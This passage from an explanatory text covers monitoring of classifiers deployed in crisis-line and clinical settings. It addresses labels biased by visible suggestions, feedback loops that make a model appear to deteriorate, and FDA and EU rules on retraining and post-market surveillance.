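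A hidden-output sample reduces this bias. The service hides the model's suggestions in a random sample of conversations, say 5%, so responders label them as they did before. In the example, measured recall in this sample would be 0.80, provided that the responders' own omissions are unrelated to the model's. Comparing this with the 0.87 measured when the tags are visible shows how much they inflate the score. At a line with 200 conversations a day, the sample would grow by about 3,650 conversations a year, and developers can give them extra weight in training.

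Suggestions for the tags responders enter after a conversation are the easiest to hide from them, because the person in crisis loses nothing. Another option is to have responders tag every conversation before they see the suggestions, and to store both versions. This produces more independent labels but saves staff less time. Hiding triage flags is much harder to justify once staff rely on them, though *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that Schinkel and colleagues monitored a deployed hospital model in real time while withholding its output from clinicians.

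A different loop arises when the label is a later event. Suppose that 30 of 100 people who write in a certain way would attempt suicide without help. The model flags all 100, and the service prevents 20 of the attempts. Only 10 attempts are then recorded, a rate of 10%, so a model retrained on these records will underestimate the risk that the next person who writes this way would face without help. The review also describes work by Kim and colleagues showing that such loops can make a successful model appear to deteriorate. Monitoring that accounted for this effect avoided harmful decisions to retrain.

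### Rules on changed models

Legal duties depend mainly on what the maker intends the software to do. In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The maker of an authorised device normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get approval in advance for specified changes. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will carry out and test them, and their benefits and risks. It could cover quarterly retraining if each retrained model must meet a minimum recall, but a new use for the model would probably fall outside it.

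Monitoring plans appear uncommon even among regulated products. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and review data on a device throughout its life. The EU's AI Act will also require providers to have a monitoring system for high-risk AI once those duties take effect. High-risk uses include triage of patients in emergency healthcare. A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, but a change does not count as substantial if the provider specified it in advance and the first assessment covered it.

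These rules are most likely to apply to a commercial product that detects disease or drug side effects in hospital notes. A crisis line's own tagger, used only to fill in a form after the conversation, is probably outside the device rules in both places. It is less clear whether the rules cover classifiers used to decide who gets help first. A telehealth company's crisis detector could qualify as a device if its maker presents it as a way to identify patients at risk of suicide. A crisis line's queue-ordering model could fall under the AI Act's triage category if regulators treat the line as emergency healthcare.
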